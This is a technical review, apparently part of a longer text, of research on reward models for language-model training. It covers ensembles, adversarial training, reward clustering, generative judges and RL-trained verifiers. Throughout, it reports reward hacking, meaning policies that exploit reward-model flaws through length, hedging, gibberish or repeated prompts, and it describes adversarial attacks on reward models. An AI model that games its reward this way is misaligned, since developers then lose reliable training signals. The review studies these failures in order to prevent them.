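Reward models with similar accuracy on a test set can still score the answers that optimisation finds differently. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. On held-out summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. Each model also scored its own picks much higher than the other models did, and RL increased the disagreement.

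The natural remedy is an *ensemble*, which combines the scores of several reward models, for example by taking their median or by subtracting their standard deviation from their mean. If one member gives a bad answer a mistakenly high score, the others can pull the result down. There is a technical obstacle: since Bradley-Terry training fixes only score differences, one member's scores may all be ten points higher than another's, and the median would then be meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty,

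$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\big)^2,$$

which pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

Ensembles of five models were more robust than single models. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but they require much more compute because each member needs its own pretraining run.

No ensemble eliminated hacking, because the members shared some errors, which an ensemble can't correct. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused stock formats. The members had learned from the same preference data, so any bias in the data was likely to affect all of them.

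### Adversarial training

Penalising disagreement can also add noise to the reward. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured the correlation between two reward models' disagreement and gold reward. It was only −0.05 among ordinary answers, but −0.70 among answers designed to provoke disagreement. Disagreement is thus a good sign of a bad answer only when it is strong.

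Their method, Adv-RM, uses strong disagreement to find a reward model's errors before the policy does. An attacking policy learns by RL to maximise

$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y),$$

where $R_1$ is the score from the target model and $R_2$ the score from a second reward model, weighted heavily. If $R_1$ falls below the average for ordinary answers to the prompt, the attacker gets a much lower reward instead. The attacker learns to write texts that the target scores highly and the second model scores very low.

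Bukharin and colleagues attacked three of the best public reward models. Human annotators judged the attacks successful in 100% of cases for a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, 83% for a Nemotron model with 70 billion, and 79% for one with 340 billion. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion model to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model mostly did not work on the others.

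The repair is to add about 1,000 of these attacks to the preference data, each paired with a better ordinary answer, and retrain the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attacker no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against a conventional one. In a test with a known gold reward, however, their best result was only slightly higher.

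On RewardBench, a public test of preference judgments, the repaired model scored 84.0% and the conventional one 83.3%, a small gap given that the difference between them was very large in training. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss resist optimisation equally well, but this result suggests otherwise.

Adv-RM took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional training. Adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the policy worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar. Adv-RM also misses answers that both reward models overrate, as an ensemble would. The repaired model stays frozen while the policy trains, unlike a verifier trained alongside the policy.

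### Benchmarks and contested cases

Disagreement can also help to compare reward models. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) re-ranked ten reward models using only cases on which the models disagreed. They rewrote 1,000 prompts from six benchmarks to make them less familiar, and sampled five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models. They rescaled the reward models' scores to a common range and, for every two reward models, selected the ten pairs of answers on which those two differed most. This gave 450 cases, which Claude Sonnet 4 judged.

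The best reward model agreed with Claude in 91.6% of its cases and the worst in 24.9%. Repeating the selection with other random samples barely changed this ranking. It differed a lot from the ranking on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, where the model that came last here did much better. Claude also seems to be a reasonable judge, since it agreed with a majority of three human researchers on 94.5% of 200 pairs.

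The ten rates average 50%, as expected if the two reward models in each comparison nearly always preferred opposite answers. A rate of 24.9% therefore means that a model usually lost when the two disagreed, and its accuracy on ordinary answers may be far higher. The rescaling could also lower a model's rate if its scores are bunched together, because the selected cases would then mostly be ones where the other model strongly favors one answer.

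Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 cases chosen this way. Its overall score on RewardBench 2 rose from 56.8% to 59.9%, although its scores for safety and for keeping to the question fell. The study provides evidence about performance on unfamiliar data but not about resistance to exploitation, because they did not train any policies.

Some of the contested answers may be about equally good. In one published case, the prompt was a question about what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff. Both answers correctly explain that the other lemmings would not follow and that lemming mass suicide is a myth. A Skywork model scored the shorter answer higher, while Claude, which had to choose one, picked the longer.

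### Different scores for equally good answers

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, argue that such score differences are themselves a cause of hacking. They call a reward model *oversensitive* if it gives different scores to equally good answers. With $u$ as true quality and $\epsilon$ as the largest score gap that counts as a tie, they measure two properties:

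$$D(\epsilon) = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \epsilon \mid u(a) > u(b)\big),$$
$$S(\epsilon) = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \epsilon \mid u(a) = u(b)\big).$$

The first, *discriminative ability*, is close to what benchmarks usually test, and the second is *specificity*. A model can have perfect discriminative ability but poor specificity. Suppose quality comes in whole steps, each worth one point of score, and the model adds uniform noise of up to half a point either way. This model ranks every unequal pair correctly. But with a tolerance of 0.1 points, its specificity is $0.1 \times (2 - 0.1) = 0.19$, so it treats 81% of equally good pairs as different.

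In one example, a Skywork model scored answers to a request to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019. It gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who did not win a title that year, got −18.8, slightly more than Farah. In a larger test of four popular reward models, discriminative ability was 93% to 99%, but specificity was only 35% to 45%.

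GRPO can turn tiny differences in reward into a strong training signal. If four of the eight equally good answers in a group score 2.01 instead of 2.00 because they hedge more, their advantages are +1 and the others' are −1, the same as if four answers were right and four wrong. If the reward model scores hedging slightly higher on every prompt, the policy will learn to hedge.

Viswanathan and colleagues produced this effect deliberately. They trained a reward model on pairs in which 80% favoured the correct answer and 20% favoured the more hedged of two equally correct (or equally wrong) answers. The policy's correctness improved, then fell, while its answers used more and more words like "possibly".

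Their remedy, *reward clustering*, replaces the raw scores with a few levels. The reward model scores each answer four times while randomly switching off 2% of its units, which gives a rough estimate of its uncertainty. Answers whose scores are probably within a set distance of each other go into one cluster and get the same whole-number reward. Clustering reduced the hedging and preserved correctness. Averaging the four scores, a kind of ensemble that takes little compute, did not improve the measurements on the larger test, which fits the earlier finding that ensemble members need to differ substantially.

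Clustering also loses information. For one Skywork model, specificity rose from 42% to 53% and discriminative ability fell only from 99% to 97%, but the share of prompts on which every good answer outscored every bad one fell from 99% to 75%.

The results in ordinary RL are mixed. Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on instructions, mathematics and general chat, with a weak and a strong KL penalty. The table shows average accuracy on the MATH benchmark over three runs, where the policy scored 47.2% before training. GRM is a scalar model whose training includes a text-generation loss, and ArmoRM is a scalar model that combines scores for several qualities.

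| Reward model | Raw scores, weak penalty | Clustered, weak penalty | Raw scores, strong penalty | Clustered, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

Clustering helped most where using the raw scores hurt performance most. Across three benchmarks, it improved results by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons. Viswanathan and colleagues count no significant losses, but that count depends on how much the runs varied. With Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, one of the three clustered runs collapsed, lowering the average to 33.4%. For GRM, the stronger penalty alone helped more than clustering did. Clustering also made training about 15% slower.

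### Prompts from another source

The policy may also train on prompts unlike those in the reward model's data, which combines out-of-distribution data with policy-induced shift. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested remedies under both conditions in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. They trained scalar reward models on one preference dataset, took the policy's prompts from another, and used a larger model trained on the second dataset to provide the gold reward.

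With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model as the base, each existing remedy tested failed either during RL or under best-of-$n$ selection. The gold reward with GRM rose during RL but fell under best-of-$n$. With ODIN, which separates quality from length, the gold reward fell during RL and rose slightly under best-of-$n$.

Zhang and colleagues proposed training one network on two tasks. The network turns a prompt and an answer into a vector $f(x,y)$. One output layer, $w_S$, computes the usual preference score, and another, $w_M$, predicts ratings $\mathbf{r}$ of separate qualities such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. The loss is the sum

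$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(w_S^\top (f(x,y_a) - f(x,y_b))\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert w_M^\top f(x,y) - \mathbf{r}\rVert^2.$$

The second term should make the network represent several kinds of quality, so an answer can't easily get a high score through one superficial feature. With this model, gold reward kept rising in RL and under best-of-$n$ up to $n = 405$. The preference score alone worked about as well as the average of both outputs, so the rest of the training loop can stay the same. Averaging the scores of two separately trained models worked in RL, but under best-of-$n$ it did worse than the plain preference model because the ratings model was too weak.

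The joint model was also more accurate on RewardBench, scoring 71.0% compared with 64.2% for a plain scalar model trained on 40,000 preference pairs. With ten times as many pairs, the gap shrank from 6.8 to 4.6 points, with scores of 72.8% and 68.2%. The method needs ratings of separate qualities, which are harder to collect than preferences, though the experiments used only about 20,000 ratings in the smaller setting.

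The size of the base model mattered too. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Gemma with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, neither the plain scalar model nor GRM showed clear hacking on the new prompts, although the joint model still achieved a higher gold reward. Part of the failure with Gemma therefore came from the weak base model rather than the scalar design. All the reward models in these comparisons were scalar, so the experiment doesn't show whether a generative judge would have done better on the new prompts.

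## Do generative reward models judge unfamiliar data better?

Generative reward models usually judge unfamiliar data better. When researchers train a language model that outputs a verdict and a scalar model from the same base model and preference data, the language model tends to do better on benchmarks from other sources, while the two perform similarly on held-out data from the training source. But part of the published lead comes from running the generative model many times, and some designs that sound generative do worse than a scalar model. Most of the evidence is accuracy on fixed test sets, which poorly predicts how well a judge performs over a long training run.

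### One base model, several judges

In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge answers in several forms. They trained it on UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 preference pairs about general instructions, and tested it on held-out UltraFeedback pairs and on RewardBench, which covers ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

Two of the models were discriminative, a scalar model and PairRM, which reads both answers together. The other two were an answer-only judge and a reasoning judge. The reasoning judge wrote its own analyses of the training pairs, and DPO then raised the probability of analyses that reached the right verdict relative to those that reached the wrong one.

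On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, all four models scored about 73% to 74%. But on RewardBench, the reasoning judge scored 81.9% and the answer-only judge 78.9%, both ahead of the two discriminative models. The two judges scored about the same on chat, hard chat and reasoning. On safety, the reasoning judge scored 91.0%, while PairRM, the better of the discriminative models, scored 81.8%.

The reasoning judge's scores come from a majority vote over 32 sampled analyses. The training had three rounds, each on a different third of the data, and the paper's appendix gives the accuracy after each round with and without voting:

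| Training round | UltraFeedback, one analysis | UltraFeedback, 32 votes | RewardBench, one analysis | RewardBench, 32 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.3 | 71.3 | 78.3 | 81.3 |
| 2 | 71.7 | 73.0 | 78.5 | 81.9 |
| 3 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 79.2 | 82.6 |

The headline figure of 81.9% matches the second round. With a single analysis, the same judge scored 78.5%, slightly below the answer-only judge. Even after the third round, it led by only 0.3 points, well within the sampling error of a benchmark with about 3,000 pairs. So the reasoning judge's overall lead comes from voting.

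The answer-only judge's lead over the scalar model comes from its generative form, because neither model writes an analysis and voting on a one-token verdict does little more than pick the more probable token. The cause of the safety result is less clear. Voting added 3.5 points to the reasoning judge's overall score, so it probably explains only part of the 9-point lead on safety.

Mahan and colleagues repeated the experiment with UltraInteract, a training set about mathematics, code and logic, and the reward models differed much more. The scalar model scored about 94% on held-out UltraInteract pairs but below 50% on RewardBench's reasoning category. It picked the worse answer more often than not in that category, presumably because it had learned a cue that favored worse answers in the new data. The answer-only judge scored 70.8% on the same category, and the reasoning judge scored 87.2%.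 On the held-out UltraInteract pairs, the reasoning judge scored lower than the scalar model, at 90.2% with voting and 85.6% without.

An untrained Llama judge, prompted to reason before its verdict, scored 76.6% on that category, so preference training had left the answer-only judge worse than the untrained one. In the other three categories, the untrained judge scored 78.0% and the trained reasoning judge scored 75.0%.

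### The same comparison without reasoning

Wang and colleagues' answer-only judge gives cleaner evidence about the effect of the generative format itself, because it works without written analysis or voting. They trained this judge and a scalar model on the same 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a general preference dataset, using Llama models of two sizes. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 held-out pairs, on RewardBench and on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

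| Model | Unified-Feedback | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench average | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, 8B | 69.3 | 80.7 | 73.5 | 74.9 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Judge, 8B | 66.8 | 88.6 | 79.3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| Scalar, 3B | 68.3 | 86.6 | 71.6 | 71.9 | 61.1 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Judge, 3B | 65.3 | 87.9 | 78.8 | 77.5 | 71.1 | 78.8 | 77.2 |

The scalar model beats the judge by 2.5 to 3 points on familiar data, but the judge leads by about 6 points on RewardBench. With only 1,000 test pairs, chance alone could produce a 2.5-point gap on the familiar data, though the scalar model scored higher at both model sizes. The RewardBench gap is too large to be due to chance, and it appears in every category. On HHH-Alignment, the smaller judge leads by only about one point and does worse than its scalar counterpart on harmlessness.

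These judges are the plain versions. The full GRAM model adds label smoothing and an extra training stage. It scored 85.1% on RewardBench at the larger size, 11 points above the plain scalar model, and 70.4% on the held-out pairs, about one point above the scalar model.

### How deep the difference goes

The two designs look very different, but Wang and colleagues show that they minimise almost the same loss. When answer $y_a$ is better and label smoothing moves a fraction $\epsilon$ of the target probability to "B", the judge's loss is

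$$L = -(1-\epsilon)\log \pi(\text{A}) - \epsilon \log \pi(\text{B}).$$

Let $m = Z_a - Z_b$ be the gap between the raw outputs for the two tokens. As before, $\pi(\text{A}) = \sigma(m)$ if the judge divides its probability between these tokens alone, and so

$$\pi(\text{B}) = 1 - \sigma(m) = e^{-m}\sigma(m).$$

Taking logarithms gives $\log \pi(\text{B}) = \log\sigma(m) - m$. Substituting both probabilities into the loss,

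$$L = -(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \epsilon\big(\log\sigma(m) - m\big) = -\log\sigma(m) + \epsilon m.$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss with $Z_a - Z_b$ in place of the difference between two scalar scores. On its own, this term keeps falling as the margin $m = Z_a - Z_b$ grows, so training pushes the model towards ever greater confidence. The second term, $\epsilon(Z_a - Z_b)$, penalises large margins and gives the loss a minimum where $\sigma(m) = 1-\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the value that Wang and colleagues chose, this minimum is at $m = \log 9 \approx 2.2$.

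The smoothing penalty isn't specific to generative models, since a developer could add $\epsilon(r(x,y_a) - r(x,y_b))$ to a scalar model's loss. It also explains little of the gap. Smoothing raised the smaller judge's RewardBench score from 78.8% to 80.2%, but the judge was already 6 points ahead of the scalar model without it.

The architectures are close as well. A language model turns its input into a vector $h$, the hidden state, and gets the raw output for each token by multiplying $h$ by a vector that belongs to that token. A scalar model multiplies $h$ by a new vector $w$ instead. With $c$ for the judge's instructions, the two margins are

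$$m_{\text{scalar}} = w^\top\big(h(x,y_a) - h(x,y_b)\big), \qquad m_{\text{judge}} = (u_A - u_B)^\top h(c,x,y_a,y_b),$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the vectors for the tokens "A" and "B". Both margins are linear in hidden states, and both go into the same loss. What distinguishes the judge is that its final vectors come from pretraining, that it reads an instruction to compare the answers, and that it reads both answers at once. A 6-point gap on unfamiliar data must therefore come from these differences in input and starting point, or from how training acts on them.

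Reading both answers at once is probably not enough by itself, because PairRM does that too and still scored lower on RewardBench than the answer-only judge of Mahan and colleagues.

### Rewards read off the likelihood of an answer

A language model can also score answers without any verdict or added layer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, trains a policy directly on preference pairs, and the trained policy defines an *implicit reward*

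$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training and $\beta$ a constant. An answer gets a high reward if training has made its text more probable. The paper left open how well this generalises compared with an explicit reward function.

Later work found that implicit rewards generalise worse than a scalar model. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), they were on average 3% less accurate on out-of-distribution data, and 7% less accurate in the worst case.

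This may not count against generative judges, because an implicit reward model has a different design, even though its reward also comes from a language model's token probabilities. A judge is given the whole answer and asked to assess it, and only the probability of the verdict token matters. An implicit reward model is given no such request, and its reward is a sum over the answer's own tokens, each scored by its probability given the preceding ones.

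Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the weakness to this sum. Suppose a preferred answer contains the word "large" where a paraphrase has "big". Training makes "large" more probable at that point. Since the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, "big" tends to become less probable, and the paraphrase can lose reward even though it means the same thing. In a scalar model with fixed hidden states, one training step on a pair changes the score of any other answer $y$ to the same prompt in proportion to

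$$h(x,y)^\top\big(h(x,y_a) - h(x,y_b)\big).$$

The words of $y$ enter only through its hidden state. If the network represents "large" and "big" similarly, both answers gain.

Razin and colleagues compared implicit and scalar reward models using six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, all trained on UltraFeedback. The implicit models were less accurate than the scalar ones on paraphrased or translated test answers, but did as well or better on mathematics and code. So a change of wording hurts implicit models more than scalar ones, but a change of subject doesn't seem to.

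They also reject a more obvious explanation, that learning is harder for an implicit model because it must learn to produce correct answers as well as recognise them. They prove that an implicit model can separate right from wrong answers by a margin $\delta$ while its chance of producing a right one grows by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If that factor is ten and the model started with one chance in a trillion, it ends with at most one in a hundred billion. In an experiment with routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, the implicit model recognised correct routes on new networks with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the scalar model, even though it could not produce any correct routes itself.

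The same paper also considers the answer-only judge, in a version that scores one answer at a time by the probability of "Yes", and finds that its main conclusions about scalar models hold for this judge too. This is consistent with the algebra above, where both margins are linear functions of a hidden state. The results on implicit rewards are therefore evidence against using likelihoods as rewards, but they don't change the case for prompted judges.

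### Whole solutions and single steps

For problems with a right answer, a verifier can judge a solution as a whole or check each step separately. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared discriminative and generative verifiers of both kinds, four in total. The generative ones wrote an analysis first, and their score was the probability of a final "Yes", averaged over several sampled analyses. All four learned from labelled examples, without RL.

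In mathematics the results matched earlier work. The generative verifiers were better than the discriminative ones at choosing the best of 16 solutions. The step checker beat the verifier of whole solutions among the discriminative verifiers but was slightly behind it among the generative ones. The ranking changed on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-choice questions in 14 fields, including law and health. The generative verifier of whole solutions was the best of the four overall and did not do notably worse than the others in any field. The generative step checker came last.

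Lee and colleagues then tested the verifiers trained on MMLU-Pro on other benchmarks. The generative verifier of whole solutions also did best on graduate-level science questions. On medical and legal examinations, both generative verifiers clearly beat both discriminative ones, even though the generative step checker had been weak on MMLU-Pro. These examinations differed from the training data mostly in source, since MMLU-Pro already covers law and health.

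The step checker has trouble with long solutions because it stops at the first step it considers wrong and rejects the whole solution. Two kinds of mistake become more likely as solutions grow. The first is rejecting a correct solution because the checker wrongly flags a sound step. If it does this 2% of the time, independently at each step, a correct 10-step solution passes with probability $0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$, and a 50-step solution with probability 0.36. The second is rejecting a solution for a real error that a later step corrects. In a set of mathematical solutions with human labels for every step, 15.3% reached the right answer despite a wrong step, and the step checkers did particularly badly on these.

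On MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell much faster for the step checkers than for the verifiers of whole solutions as solutions got longer. Across fields, the generative step checker's gain over simple majority voting correlated at −0.61 with the average number of steps. For the generative verifier of whole solutions, the correlation was +0.40, but with only 14 fields that could easily be chance.

The training data may have made this worse. A larger model, QwQ-32B, wrote the example analyses, and Lee and colleagues kept only those whose verdicts matched the labels. Each example for the whole-solution verifier needed one matching verdict, while each example for the step checker needed a match at every step up to the first error, so the filter removed mostly long solutions from the step checker's data. It left 94,156 examples for the step checker and 171,780 for the whole-solution verifier. The step labels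 also came from a language model, and some of them must be wrong. Attempts to repair the labels and relax the filter did not improve the step checker, but they brought back few of the missing long solutions, so they don't really test this explanation.

As in Mahan and colleagues' work, repeated sampling helped the generative models. On MMLU-Pro, each of the generative models' scores was an average over ten analyses, and in the mathematical tests the generative step checker sometimes did worse than the discriminative models when it had only a few analyses. The best verifier also took 0.057 seconds per solution, over a hundred times as long as either discriminative verifier.

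### Predicting success from a partial solution

The largest reported gains on unfamiliar data come from *value models*, or critics, rather than reward models. A critic reads a partial solution and predicts how likely the current policy is to finish it correctly. The reward still comes from checking the final answer, and the RL algorithm uses the critic's predictions to work out which parts of the solution deserve credit for it. Like a reward model, a critic can return a number directly or reason first.

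Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, compared the two. Their generative critic writes an analysis and then a whole number from 0 to 10, which they rescale to a probability. They trained both critics on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems, and measured the mean squared error of their predictions on four sets of problems:

| Test data | Shift | Scalar critic | Generative critic | Reduction in error |
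|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | none | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20.3% |
| MATH-500, easier problems | mild | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39.3% |
| AIME 2024, harder problems | moderate | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 52.5% |
| GPQA, science questions | high | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 48.5% |

The relative advantage is much larger on unfamiliar data, although it does not rise steadily as the data become less familiar. The absolute gap is widest on MATH-500, which has the mildest shift. The scalar critic's error is lower on AIME 2024 than on its own training distribution, probably because the policy fails most of these problems, so a prediction near zero is usually about right. The percentages therefore reflect both how unfamiliar each set is and how predictable its outcomes are.

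The two critics also differ in more than form. The generative critic was first trained to imitate analyses written by GPT-5, then trained with RL on the outcomes of the policy's own solutions, and its prompt includes the policy's size and average success rate. Removing those two details from the prompt made little difference, raising the error from 0.051 to 0.058, but the RL stage was essential. After imitation alone, the error was 0.137, about twice that of the scalar critic. The critic had learned to imitate a poor predictor, since GPT-5's own error was 0.129.

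Shan and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect reasoning to help. A transformer that answers immediately runs the same number of layers however hard the question is. Some value functions are believed to need more sequential steps than that, and a larger model with the same depth limit would not help. Writing out intermediate results adds steps. Consistent with this, their scalar critics improved little between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters and varied a lot between random seeds, while their generative critics improved steadily with size. But the theory concerns worst cases and allows for much longer analyses than critics write in practice, so it can't be used to predict how much reasoning helps on ordinary mathematics problems.

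### Why the form might matter

*Reuse of pretraining* has the most support. A language model can already compare answers before any preference training. Mahan and colleagues' untrained Llama judge scored between 75% and 78% on RewardBench (the paper gives both figures) when it reasoned and voted, about as well as many models trained for the purpose. Preference training corrects some of its habits. In one example, a user asked for two species that live in the ocean. One assistant replied "Dolphin and shark" and another listed three animals. The untrained judge picked the longer list for its detail, while the trained judge picked the shorter one because the user had asked for two. But training can also overwrite the ability to compare, as seems to have happened on UltraInteract. It may overwrite less in a judge that keeps its original output layer and task.

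Several other results are consistent with this. When Wang and colleagues added a text-generation loss to the 8-billion-parameter scalar model, which should keep it closer to an ordinary language model, its RewardBench score rose from 74.1% to 77.4%, closing more than half of the gap to the judge. GRAM has an extra training stage that uses no preference labels and teaches the model to write two answers to each prompt. Removing this stage lowered its score by 3.9 points. When Lee and colleagues trained verifiers on a single field, performance fell much less for the generative ones than for the discriminative ones, as one would expect if the generative ones had less to learn from the labels.

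Some evidence points the other way. The text-generation loss lowered the 3-billion-parameter scalar model's score from 72.8% to 71.2%. An implicit reward model keeps every pretrained weight and adds none, but it handles paraphrase badly, so keeping the weights is evidently not enough. The model's ability to assess an answer when asked may be what helps, and an implicit reward model does not use it.

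Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge does better on unfamiliar data because its training examples are noisier. It has to process instructions and two answers in one sequence, which makes its task harder and the training data more varied, so it should overfit less. The judge's lower accuracy on familiar data fits this explanation. But the answer-only judge of Mahan and colleagues matched the scalar model on familiar data and still did better on RewardBench, so a judge can have the advantage without fitting its training data worse. None of these experiments varied the noise while keeping the form fixed. Label smoothing, another way to discourage overfitting, comes closest, and its effect was small.

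*Reasoning at test time* can't be the general explanation, because answer-only judges show the advantage without it. It may well help when the training data are narrow, as with the reasoning judge trained on UltraInteract, but the benefit depends on where the analyses come from. Mahan and colleagues also trained a judge on analyses from a model that was given the right verdict and had to justify it. After three rounds on UltraFeedback, this judge scored 73.2% on familiar data, about the same as the judge trained with DPO on its own analyses, but only 69.5% on RewardBench, compared with 82.6% for the DPO judge. With UltraInteract, their RewardBench scores were 58.2% and 79.2%, respectively.

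They suspect that the borrowed analyses differed so much from what the judge would write itself that it fell back on unfamiliar reasoning when the task changed. This judge's learning rate was also twenty times as high, which could have done similar damage. But a second comparison points to the analyses. A judge that imitated only GPT-4's analyses scored 70.5% on RewardBench, while one that imitated its own successful analyses scored about 77%.

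## Training a verifier by reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning

RL often makes a reasoning judge more accurate than SFT does. But in the most closely matched experiment, the gain almost disappeared on the hardest unfamiliar benchmark. Larger reported gains come from comparisons that also change what the judge writes, how much data it sees or which model it starts from.

### How RL trains a judge

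Reinforcement learning trains the judge as a policy. Each training case comes from a preference dataset and contains a user's request, two answers and a label marking the better one. The judge samples several judgments of the case, each an analysis followed by a verdict. A judgment receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise, and GRPO then makes the judgments with higher rewards more probable. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) sample eight judgments per case in *Think-RM*.

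Suppose that five of the eight reach the right verdict. The mean reward is 0.625, and the standard deviation is

$$\hat\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{5(1-0.625)^2 + 3(0-0.625)^2}{8-1}} \approx 0.518.$$

Each correct judgment therefore has an advantage of $0.375/0.518 \approx 0.72$, and each wrong one an advantage of $-0.625/0.518 \approx -1.21$. Wrong judgments are rarer, so each is weighted more heavily, and the advantages sum to zero. Some projects score wrong judgments −1 instead of 0, but normalisation leaves the advantages unchanged.

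Every token in a judgment receives the same advantage, so a correct verdict also reinforces any bad reasoning before it. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a judgment that correctly picks the better of two answers about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. But its analysis describes vision loss as not typical of the disease, although it is a known complication. In training, that remark would have received the same advantage as the rest of the judgment.

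Training on many samples corrects some of this. In the group above, a line of reasoning that led to the right verdict only half the time would have an average advantage of about −0.24, so RL would make it rarer. But RL doesn't remove bad reasoning that leaves the verdicts just as accurate.

### Learning from verdicts or from another model's reasoning

SFT can use the same dataset in two ways. With SFT on verdicts, the model learns to predict the label and writes no analysis, which makes it an answer-only judge. SFT on reasoning needs analyses to imitate. Hong and colleagues had QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, write ten analyses of each case, and kept the longest one that reached the right verdict. In the notation used earlier for reasoning judges, the loss is

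$$-\log v(z \mid x,y_a,y_b) - \log v(I \mid x,y_a,y_b,z).$$

The first term sums the losses over every token of the analysis $z$, which is often more than a thousand tokens long, while the second covers only the verdict $I$. Most of the training signal therefore concerns the wording of the analysis, and the loss penalises an equally sound analysis that is worded differently.

Chen and colleagues instead got their examples by giving models such as OpenAI's o3 the right verdict and asking for a justification. This is risky because a model given the answer can justify it without working it out. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) sometimes revealed the better answer to the pretrained models that wrote examples for their judge, DeepSeek-GRM. Some of the resulting critiques contained shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks.

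### Why RL might generalise better

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu and colleagues, 2025) is the usual source for the claim that RL generalises better than SFT. In its experiments on a card game and a navigation task, models trained with RL coped with changed rules and images, while those trained with SFT tended to memorise the training rules. Chen and colleagues cite this result as their reason for adding an RL stage to their judge. *Trust but Verify!*, a survey by Venktesh and colleagues, also credits RL with better generalisation and warns that verifiers trained by SFT can be brittle.

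The argument for training judges by RL instead of SFT has two parts. First, SFT on reasoning teaches the judge to continue another model's text, but in use it has to continue its own, and one unusual sentence early on can lead it into text unlike anything in its training. RL trains the judge on its own analyses, including the ones that go wrong. Second, RL doesn't prescribe any wording, so the judge can keep the ways of reasoning it already had and change them only where they produce wrong verdicts.

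Mahan and colleagues found that a judge trained to imitate its own successful analyses did better on RewardBench than one trained to imitate GPT-4's. Both judges learned by supervised fine-tuning, so a developer can get at least some of the benefit of self-written reasoning without reinforcement learning.

The experiments of Chu and colleagues are also weaker evidence about verifiers than their paper's title suggests. The tasks did not involve judging answers, and RL started from a model that had already gone through SFT because it needed this to keep its output in a stable format. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, proposes closing the gap between SFT and RL by filtering the SFT data. GRPO filters its data automatically, because when the sampled verdicts on a case are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the case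 has no effect. If filtering explains much of why RL generalizes better, carefully selecting SFT examples should provide much of the same benefit.

### Fixed labels and fixed answers

RL gives the judge fresh analyses to learn from, but the answers it judges still come from a fixed dataset. If a policy trained against the judge starts to write a kind of bad answer that the dataset lacks, the judge has not been trained to reject it, whether it learned by SFT or by RL. RL on fixed labels therefore does not directly address policy-induced shift, the problem that joint training in *RL Tango* is meant to solve.

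RL can also reinforce shortcuts in the labels. If the longer answer were better in 70% of the pairs, a judge that always picked the longer answer would earn an average reward of 0.7. RL would favour analyses that praise length until the judge found something that worked better.

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) guard against one such shortcut, a preference for whichever answer comes first. They give the judge each pair in both orders and reward it only if both verdicts are right. The training pairs are narrow, however. For 17,000 of the 22,000 pairs, a language model produced the worse answer by altering the user's request and answering the altered version. A judge can get such pairs right by checking whether an answer fits the request, but that won't help much against a policy that answers the right question badly.

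### The closest match

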